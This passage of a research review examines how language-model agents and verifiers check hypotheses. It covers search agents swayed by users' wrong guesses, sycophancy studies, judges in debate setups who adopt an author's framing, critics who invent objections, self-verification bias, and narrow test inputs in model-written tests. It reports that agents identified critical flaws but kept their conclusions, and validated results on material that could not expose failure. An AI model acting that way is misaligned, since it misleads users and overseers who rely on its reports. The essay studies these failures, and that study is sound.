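Sycophancy is a poor explanation for Luna and Sol's errors. A sycophantic agent should side with the user even after reading that the guess was wrong, but these two rarely or never did. This evidence is imperfect, because the worlds in which they found counter-evidence despite the guess may have been unusually clear. If sycophancy played a part, it probably affected their choice of queries, where it is hard to distinguish from copying the name.

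For GLM-5, Haiku and MiniMax, sycophancy is a more plausible explanation, but so is trust in the user's guess. An agent that only counted documents would find three on each side, and might reasonably let the guess break the tie. That doesn't fit GLM-5 very well, because having a guess to rely on should have made it less likely to decline to choose. It declined in 21% of worlds without the guess and 22% with it.

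In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested trust more directly, using multiple-choice questions and no search. They added a sentence supporting a wrong answer and varied its supposed source. The four models, including Luna, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, followed the sentence far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, than when it began "I believe the answer is". When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

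They also told the models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. This made little difference to how often the models followed the user, although separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer. If seeking approval were the main cause, hiding the answer from the user should have made more difference. Training could still have given the models a general habit of agreeing, regardless of who sees the answer.

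How often a model defers to the user on multiple-choice questions doesn't predict what happens in a search. Shapira and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time when it contradicted its own, compared with 21% for Opus 5. (Half of these suggestions were correct.) Yet neither model lost accuracy in Xiao and Yu's worlds. In the multiple-choice test, the model only had to give a letter and had nothing to check the claim against, while Xiao and Yu's user asked for a check and the agent had documents to read. Sonnet 5 seems to accept a bare assertion easily but give it up once it finds better evidence.

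### The same test with real documents

Pagadala and colleagues used a much larger collection and a search tool that compares meanings, so a repeated name should have less effect. Their questions come from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions with about 100,000 documents to search. The wrong hint was an answer the same model had given without documents. The table shows the results for two open-weight models on 100 questions.

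| Model | Hint | Correct answers | Answers that gave the wrong hint | Documents with the answer that appeared in results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | none | 29% | 2% | 50% |
| | wrong | 26% | 10% | 51% |
| | correct | 46% | 2% | 58% |
| Nemotron | none | 13% | 3% | 25% |
| | wrong | 19% | 21% | 31% |
| | correct | 34% | 1% | 35% |

The wrong hint made both agents more likely to give the answer it suggested, but it did not keep the right documents out of their search results. The pages Qwen3.5 retrieved with and without the hint differed about as much as the pages from two runs without it. With the hint, Qwen3.5's queries named the wrong answer 9 percentage points more often, compared with a 65-point increase for Luna.

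This suggests that the large drop in surfacing for Luna and Sol depends partly on the keyword tool and the tiny collections. The models and questions also differed, which may explain some of the drop. Accuracy had less room to fall, because the agents answered most of these questions wrongly without any hint. Nemotron's accuracy rose with the wrong hint, but repeating one Qwen3.5 run changed that model's accuracy by four points, so small differences mean little.

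In a separate experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave models passages that contained the right answer, with or without a wrong answer earlier in the conversation. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57% when the wrong answer appeared as Nemotron's own confident statement. The user had expressed no opinion to agree with, so a model can read the evidence and still give the wrong answer without being sycophantic. When a user insisted on the same wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40%.

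In the search runs, the two agents adopted a wrong hint in 20% of episodes when the user gave it and 15% when it appeared as the assistant's own guess, but the wording of the hint also differed. With identical wording, the average difference disappeared because the two models differed in opposite directions. Qwen3.5 adopted the hint 7 percentage points more often when it came from the user, and Nemotron 7 points less often.

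Xiao and Yu's self-generated seeds can't show whether it matters who made the guess, because the worlds are invented. A model knows nothing about the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, for example, so it can't form a serious hypothesis about them. Stating a hypothesis changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only statistically significant change was an improvement for GLM-5.

Models form more serious hypotheses about real topics. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the information in search queries first appeared and found that more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from documents. To test how much these searches depended on finding support, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer. Without search, models answered an average of 26% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When they searched the remaining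 documents, this fell to 6%.

*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. But an agent determined to confirm its guess should have kept it. These agents often gave up correct answers when they found no support, which is what an agent testing its answer should do if a true answer would normally leave a record. They wrongly trusted a collection from which the researchers had removed those records.

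### When a user's guess is worth following

A correct seed improved accuracy for all nine models in Xiao and Yu's comparison, by between 2.0 and 30.5 points. The improvement was statistically significant for seven of them. Luna gained the most, so for Luna a guess could be very helpful or very harmful. If a user's guesses are right with probability r, the average change in its accuracy is

30.5r − 43.5(1 − r)

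This is positive only when r is above 43.5/74, or about 0.59. Luna would therefore answer more questions correctly if given guesses by a user who is right 70% of the time, but fewer if the user is right half the time. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 gained at least slightly from correct guesses and had no detectable loss from wrong ones, so they could benefit from a guess even when the user's reliability is unknown.

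On the harder questions from BrowseComp-Plus, following a hint looks much safer. Qwen3.5 gained 17 points from a correct hint and lost 3 from a wrong one, so by the same calculation the hints would need to be right only about 15% of the time to break even. A wrong hint does little harm to accuracy because the search was likely to fail anyway, while a correct one gives the agent something specific to look up. But accuracy alone overstates the benefit, because it counts "I don't know" and a false confirmation as equally wrong, and a user who acts on the answer might much prefer "I don't know".

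Even a user whose guesses are fairly good may learn very little from asking an agent like Luna to check them. Luna's accuracy was about 61% without a guess, so it must have been about 92% with a correct one. With a wrong guess it was about 18%, and nearly all of the errors named the author the user had suggested. Luna therefore confirmed right guesses about 92% of the time and wrong ones about 82% of the time. If the user was 50% sure of the guess, hearing "yes" should raise that to only

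0.92 / (0.92 + 0.82) = 0.53

The user would learn more by not mentioning the guess. Luna's answer would then match a right guess about 61% of the time and a wrong one about 39% of the time, so a match would raise the user's confidence from 50% to 61%. Batista and Griffiths found the same problem with examples that depend on a person's guess.

A user may know something that the documents don't contain. *Pander Score* (2026), a measure of sycophancy, leaves out prompts in which the user offers new evidence, because a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic. Xiao and Yu's user offers no reason for the guess and admits to being unsure. Such a guess might justify searching for Corvane first, but it doesn't justify preferring Corvane to a firsthand record that names someone else.

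Making a model defer less doesn't necessarily improve this judgement. Opus 5 resisted users' suggestions better than Sonnet 5 in the multiple-choice test, but it also adopted answers from credible sources less often, 27% of the time compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept good corrections from other sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

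### Telling agents to look for counter-evidence

In six of the models, Xiao and Yu tried two instructions to reduce the damage from a wrong guess. Under "seek disconfirming", the agent was to search for evidence against its current leading hypothesis before answering. Under "read both sides", it was to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, relative to runs with the wrong guess and no added instruction.

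| Model | Seek disconfirming: opening | Seek disconfirming: accuracy | Read both sides: opening | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

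Telling people to refute their guesses helped little in the number game, but here the first instruction helped four of the five models that the wrong guess had harmed. Sol recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy. One difference may be that a searcher who doubts Corvane can ask who else might have written the tables, while a player who doubts "goes up by two" still has to think of an informative triple.

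The instruction "Read both sides" was weaker, possibly because of its wording. An agent that has searched only for Corvane may have seen only one candidate, so it can follow the instruction without doing anything new. The result for Qwen3-Next is harder to explain. It usually had counter-evidence in its search results but didn't open it, and the instruction was meant to correct this. Yet its opening rate rose by only 4 points, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

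With the instruction, GLM-5 improved by 30.1 points while opening almost no more counter-evidence. It gained more than it had lost from the wrong guess, so it did about 9 points better with both the guess and the instruction than with neither. The instruction must have changed how it used the documents it already opened. It may have compared them more carefully, or abstained less often, since it had named no author in a fifth of worlds even without a guess.

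With the "Seek disconfirming" instruction, MiniMax, by contrast, again opened counter-evidence about as often as it had without a guess, but its accuracy fell by another 10.5 points. The instruction refers to the agent's current hypothesis, which may no longer be the user's. If MiniMax had already read a firsthand record and switched to Vantiel, it would then have looked for evidence against Vantiel, which it could have found in the three documents that name Corvane. Xiao and Yu don't test this explanation, but the order of searches and document openings in their logs could help check it.

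All of these runs began with a wrong guess, so they don't show how often the same instruction would lead an agent to abandon a correct one. Repeating the runs with correct guesses would measure this. The risk matters most for a model like MiniMax, which became less accurate after looking for more counter-evidence.

General warnings have had mixed results in other studies. In a small test with selected passages, Pagadala and colleagues found that telling a model to verify its hypothesis mostly replaced one kind of error with another. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents programming and other tasks with confident but wrong suggestions, such as "I think you need to update" followed by the name of the wrong file. The agents could often have tested these suggestions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on one set of terminal tasks fell from 67% to 36%. A system instruction to watch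 for misleading suggestions recovered only part of the models' lost performance.

Changing the search tool may work better for agents that copy the guess into their queries. Leung and Urminsky found that people updated their beliefs more when given broader search results than when prompted to correct for their own narrow searches. An agent's search tool could similarly run each query a second time without the suggested name and show both sets of results. That might help Luna and Sol, but GLM-5 and MiniMax already had the counter-evidence open when they made most of their additional mistakes.

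## Critique models checking an answer

A search agent has to find its evidence, but a critique model checking a program or a puzzle often already has all the information it needs and only has to choose what to test. It can rerun the examples and steps in the answer, or it can look for a case where the answer would fail.

Both can be positive tests, since a correct program has to work for every input, but they differ in how likely they are to fail. Whoever wrote the answer has usually tried its examples already, so those examples will probably pass even if the answer is wrong.

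In this small puzzle, the solver sees three examples and must give the output for a fourth list:

| | Input | Output | Reversing the input gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 2 1 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Example 2 | 9 5 4 | 4 5 9 | 4 5 9 |
| Example 3 | 6 2 7 | 2 6 7 | 7 2 6 |
| Question | 5 8 3 | ? | 3 8 5 |

Suppose an answer proposes the rule "reverse the list", shows that it works on examples 1 and 2, and applies it to 5 8 3 to get 3 8 5. A critique model that only repeats these steps will find no mistake. But the rule fails on example 3. The true rule is to sort the numbers, so the right answer is 3 5 8. Trying example 3 is as much a positive test as trying examples 1 and 2, because "reverse the list" predicts an output for all of them.

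If example 3 had also been in descending order, none of the examples would have refuted the rule. To object, the critique model would then have had to come up with sorting on its own and recognize that the two rules give different results for 5 8 3.

### Five judges, with and without a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how models check answers to 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and 976 competition programming problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must produce the output for a new input grid. An answer is correct only if every cell matches. For the programming problems, a program is correct if it passes hidden tests.

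A strong model wrote each answer and a weaker model judged it. The judge saw the answer alone, the answer with its author's defence, or the answer and defence with a critic's comments. The critic was the same model as the author, in a separate role, and was free to agree or disagree. Each pair of figures below gives the percentage of all answers that the judge wrongly accepted, then the percentage that it wrongly rejected.

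| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Answer alone | With defence | With defence and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
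| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

On the puzzles, the defence made both judges more likely to accept an answer, whether it was correct or wrong. About 40% of Opus 4.6's answers were wrong. Opus 4.5 accepted roughly 40% of these when it saw only the answer, and 70% after reading the defence. But it also rejected far fewer correct answers, so the defence must have contained useful information as well as misleading arguments.

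Adding a critic reduced wrongful acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points for three of the judges. Nearly all of this effect came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later rounds of argument changed at most 6% of these judges' verdicts.

The critic did not help gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3-4B. In both cases the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking when it had a critique to read. Without a critic, 67% to 82% of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts involved some work of its own, compared with 16% to 31% with one.

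One of its mistakes concerned a program that should print 1 when the input is 0, but prints 4. The critic named that input, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge then got the result for that input wrong, writing a table that wrongly showed the program treating 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

### Taking over the author's rule

To find out how the judges reached their verdicts, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the transcripts and fill in a questionnaire. They sorted the reasoning into four kinds, and one verdict could show several of them:

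- **Verification:** the judge did work of its own, such as deriving the rule again or tracing the program.
- **Shortcut:** the judge repeated a claim as if that were a check.
- **Frame inheritance:** the judge adopted the author's rule, or its account of what should happen, and checked the answer only against that.
- **Rationalisation:** the judge built an argument for a wrong verdict.

When judges wrongly accepted an answer to a puzzle, 89% to 100% of cases showed frame inheritance, meaning that the judge adopted the author's rule and ran only the examples the author had worked through. This range held across all judges, whatever they had seen.

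In one puzzle, Opus 4.6 claimed that the four quarters of the output are the input, two mirror images of it, and the input again. Its answer had 165 wrong cells. After reading the defence, Opus 4.5 checked rows that Opus 4.6 had already checked, found that they matched, and accepted the answer. Checking the third example would have refuted the claim, because the bottom-right quarter of that example's output is not a copy of the input. When a critic was included, it objected that the input should appear only once in the output. The critic later dropped the objection, but the judge tested the objection on all five examples and rejected the answer.

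The range of 89% to 100% covers about 156 wrongful acceptances and probably overstates how consistent the pattern was. Claude Opus assigned the labels knowing whether each verdict was right, and it used a different questionnaire for each outcome. A judge that reran the author's examples might therefore have been labelled as verifying the answer if the answer was correct. No human checked the labels, and Opus models were also the author, critic and judge in one of the two puzzle pairings.

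The pattern was weaker for programs. Frame inheritance appeared in 9% to 51% of Qwen3.5-35B's wrongful acceptances, while the other two judges mostly took shortcuts. In 35% to 70% of wrongful acceptances across all three, the judge ran only test cases that the author or critic had already published, the closest equivalent to rerunning a puzzle's examples.

A critique model can also choose a good test and then take the expected result from the answer it is checking. One programming problem asks for a tree with a given number of points and a given total. Each point contributes the number of points in its branch, including itself, so the total for two points is always 2 + 1 = 3. The faulty program used the number of points as the lower limit for the total, which is too low. Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B reran the three sample inputs and an easy case with two points, and accepted the program.

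The critic's first review included an input of two points with a total of 2, which should have exposed the fault. The right output is "No", since no such tree exists. But the critic wrote "Yes" as the expected output, apparently relying on the program's own limit, and recorded a match. It later worked out the true minimum, and the judge then built a new three-point case that showed the program was wrong.

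### Objections that critics invent

Critics can make the opposite mistake and object to a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues report these errors as shares of all answers: 0.8% to 1.7% on the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on the programs. Dividing by the number of correct or wrong answers makes the critics easier to compare:

| Critic | Task | Wrong answers it endorsed | Correct answers it rejected |
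|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | puzzles | 22% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 | puzzles | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | programs | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | programs | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | programs | 37% | 16% |

Many of the objections to correct programs came from tracing the code incorrectly. In one case, Qwen3.5-122B skipped a line that lowers a counter and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the author pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the same trace. Running the program would have shown the correct output, but neither the critic nor the judge could do that.

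Such mistakes are harder to defend on the puzzles, because anyone can compare an invented rule with several examples, but they still occur. Opus 4.6 derived the right rule for one puzzle and predicted the same row as the author, but then misread a 6 in the author's grid as a 7 and objected that the colour 7 never appears in the examples. It maintained the objection after the author quoted the row again.

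Asking a judge to be sceptical can also make it invent objections. The judges' instructions were to distrust the author's defence, trace the program themselves, and find a concrete failing input before calling an answer wrong. Elasky and colleagues looked at correct programs that Qwen3.5-35B had rejected even though the author and critic agreed on them. They found that it tended to make up failing inputs, often by getting the arithmetic wrong halfway through. In one case, it described a bug that the line just above rules out.

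When this judge saw only the answer, removing the sceptical instructions raised its score from 0.66 to 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights correct and wrong answers equally. With a critic present, the score hardly changed. The same edit lowered gpt-oss-20B's score from 0.79 to 0.72, possibly in part because it returned more verdicts that the scoring program couldn't read. The effect of sceptical instructions therefore depends on the judge, much as telling search agents to seek disconfirming evidence helped some and harmed another.

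### Answers from the same model or family

If a model tends to adopt the reasoning in an answer it is checking, it should have particular trouble checking its own answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and factual questions. The models judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from models in other families.

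The researchers measured how much a verifier would help if a model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. They call this the verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 57 of the correct answers and 28 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 57 of the 85 accepted answers (67%) are correct, a gain of 7 percentage points over the model's original 60%. If the verifier had accepted only 12 of the wrong answers, the gain would have been 23 points.

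Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when those models came from a different family.

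Lu and colleagues call this a bias towards familiar reasoning, but it could also happen because the verifier makes the same mistakes as the answer it checks. A verifier that checks an answer by solving the problem again will accept any mistake that it repeats. In the list puzzle, a model whose own first idea is "reverse the list" would get 3 8 5 again and accept the answer. The researchers could separate the two explanations by rewriting another model's wrong answer in the verifier's style, without changing the mistake, and testing whether the verifier accepts it more often.

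Some models may also gain little from a second check because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When Qwen3 gives a wrong answer, it has usually already checked that answer once without catching the error.

Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic and mathematics than for most questions about facts. A verifier can check a finished Sudoku row by row without solving it, but checking a remembered fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

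Having a model check its own answers is still better than not checking them. In the debate experiment, the critics were the same models that wrote the answers, and they caught between 47% and 78% of the wrong ones.

### Adding a second model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote a text with reviews by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and a new session of Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed them.

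One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two reviews by Opus found 64 (43%). On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The mixed pair may therefore have found more errors than two Opus reviews because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because the two models differ. Reviews by the smaller Gemini model scored no better than reviews by Opus.

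The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. A program matched each reported problem to the planted errors partly by looking for Korean keywords, but in the main comparison 20 of the 30 reviews in one Opus run were in English. The experiment also does not test whether a model overlooks its own natural mistakes, since Opus planted these errors.

The reviewers found missing functions less often than factual errors. Opus found 48% of the factual errors and 19% of the missing functions, and GPT-5.4 found 58% and 21%. A reviewer that checks a text line by line is testing what it contains, but to find a missing function it has to think of something that should be there. The two kinds of error may also have differed in difficulty, and Song did not test whether the differences in detection rates were statistically significant.

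A second model also raises false alarms. Song attributes 187 of the 1,995 false alarms by the other models (9.4%) to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist. The count relies on keywords that nobody checked by hand, and some of the other "false" alarms may have pointed to real errors that Song had not planted.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

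A verifier might accept many wrong answers because it reruns only the answers' own examples, or because it tries the right counterexample but misreads the result, as gpt-oss-20B did. It might also find the mistake and accept the answer anyway.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs in which an agent carried out a research task and then reviewed its report. In 82.5% of them, the agent identified a critical flaw but left its conclusion unchanged. In 69.0%, it took a shortcut, such as validating its result on material that could not have exposed a failure. A model assigned these labels, and the researchers are less confident in the ones about how agents reviewed and revised their work.

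How often a verifier accepts wrong answers also depends on which model wrote them. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier whose acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing them became stronger. The verifier need not have checked the answers differently, because stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

A verifier's acceptance rate doesn't prove whether it looks for confirmation or for counterexamples. Some of the strictest checkers are simple programs that compare an answer with the official one and never look for counterexamples. In one test on mathematics problems, such a program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, and on general science questions these programs rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. A program of this kind may reject "0.5" because the official answer is "1/2".

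The same applies to AceMath-7B-RM, the scoring model that rejected 39% of correct answers. It returns only a score, with no record of tests. Problem difficulty can also change the rejection rate. Another verifier in the survey rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. To find out how a verifier tests answers, researchers need to record the cases it tries and the result it expects from each.

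### Yes-or-no questions about a draft

One early method, Chain-of-Verification, does produce such a record. Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced it in 2023. A model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them and revises the draft. A question can contain the claim ("Did Corvane write the tables?") or leave it open ("Who wrote the tables?"). The researchers found that open questions worked better and that models tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

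An open question leaves out the claim being checked, so a tendency to say "yes" can't decide the answer. But it doesn't require the model to treat its draft as doubtful. A model that has Corvane stored as the author of the tables will still answer "Corvane".

This comparison used models from 2023, and newer ones may be less inclined to agree. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues repeated the comparison. Both asked their verifiers whether a given answer was correct, which is a yes-or-no question. A simple way to test whether newer models agree less would be to put the same facts to a current model in both forms, with equal numbers of true and false claims.

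### The inputs that models choose for software tests

Software tests give the clearest record of what a model chose to check, because each one states an input and the result that the program should return. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, collected 14,320 sets of tests that four models, including GPT-5.4, had written for 895 complicated Java functions. They then counted how often the working tests tried particular kinds of input:

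| Input | Share of applicable cases tested |
|---|---|
| true and false | over 93% |
| an empty text or list | 38.8% |
| a missing value ("null") | 34.8% |
| a negative number | 23.8% |

The models also rarely tested how a function recovers from an error. Shi and colleagues removed each piece of recovery code in turn and reran the tests to see whether any test failed. The average score was 0.10 out of 1. Similar but smaller gaps appeared in simpler functions.

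The researchers call this a happy-path bias, a preference for ordinary inputs that earlier studies had also found in tests written by people. Some of the gaps may be reasonable, because the researchers expected the tests to include a negative number for every numerical input, even if the function would never receive one. Their program also missed some inputs that the tests computed instead of writing out. Neither problem is likely to explain the low score for recovery code, because the researchers measured that score by running the tests.

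*Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a media library that lets users add cover art. Human testers included a test that uploads a PDF instead of an image. GPT-4o and a Llama model both left it out.

A test with an unusual input can still miss a bug if the model copies the expected result from the faulty program. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied this in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, using 11 models and 318 Java functions that had contained real bugs. One function should return "true" when two pieces of text contain the same characters, but the faulty version returned "false" if Java stored them in different formats. A model that read the faulty version chose an input that reveals the bug, "abc" in two formats. But its test expects "false", so the faulty program passes and the corrected one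 fails.

Models wrote tests of this kind more often, and tests that exposed the bug less often, when they saw the faulty code instead of the corrected version. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model first describe what the function should do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. Adding the description made little difference if the faulty code stayed in the prompt.
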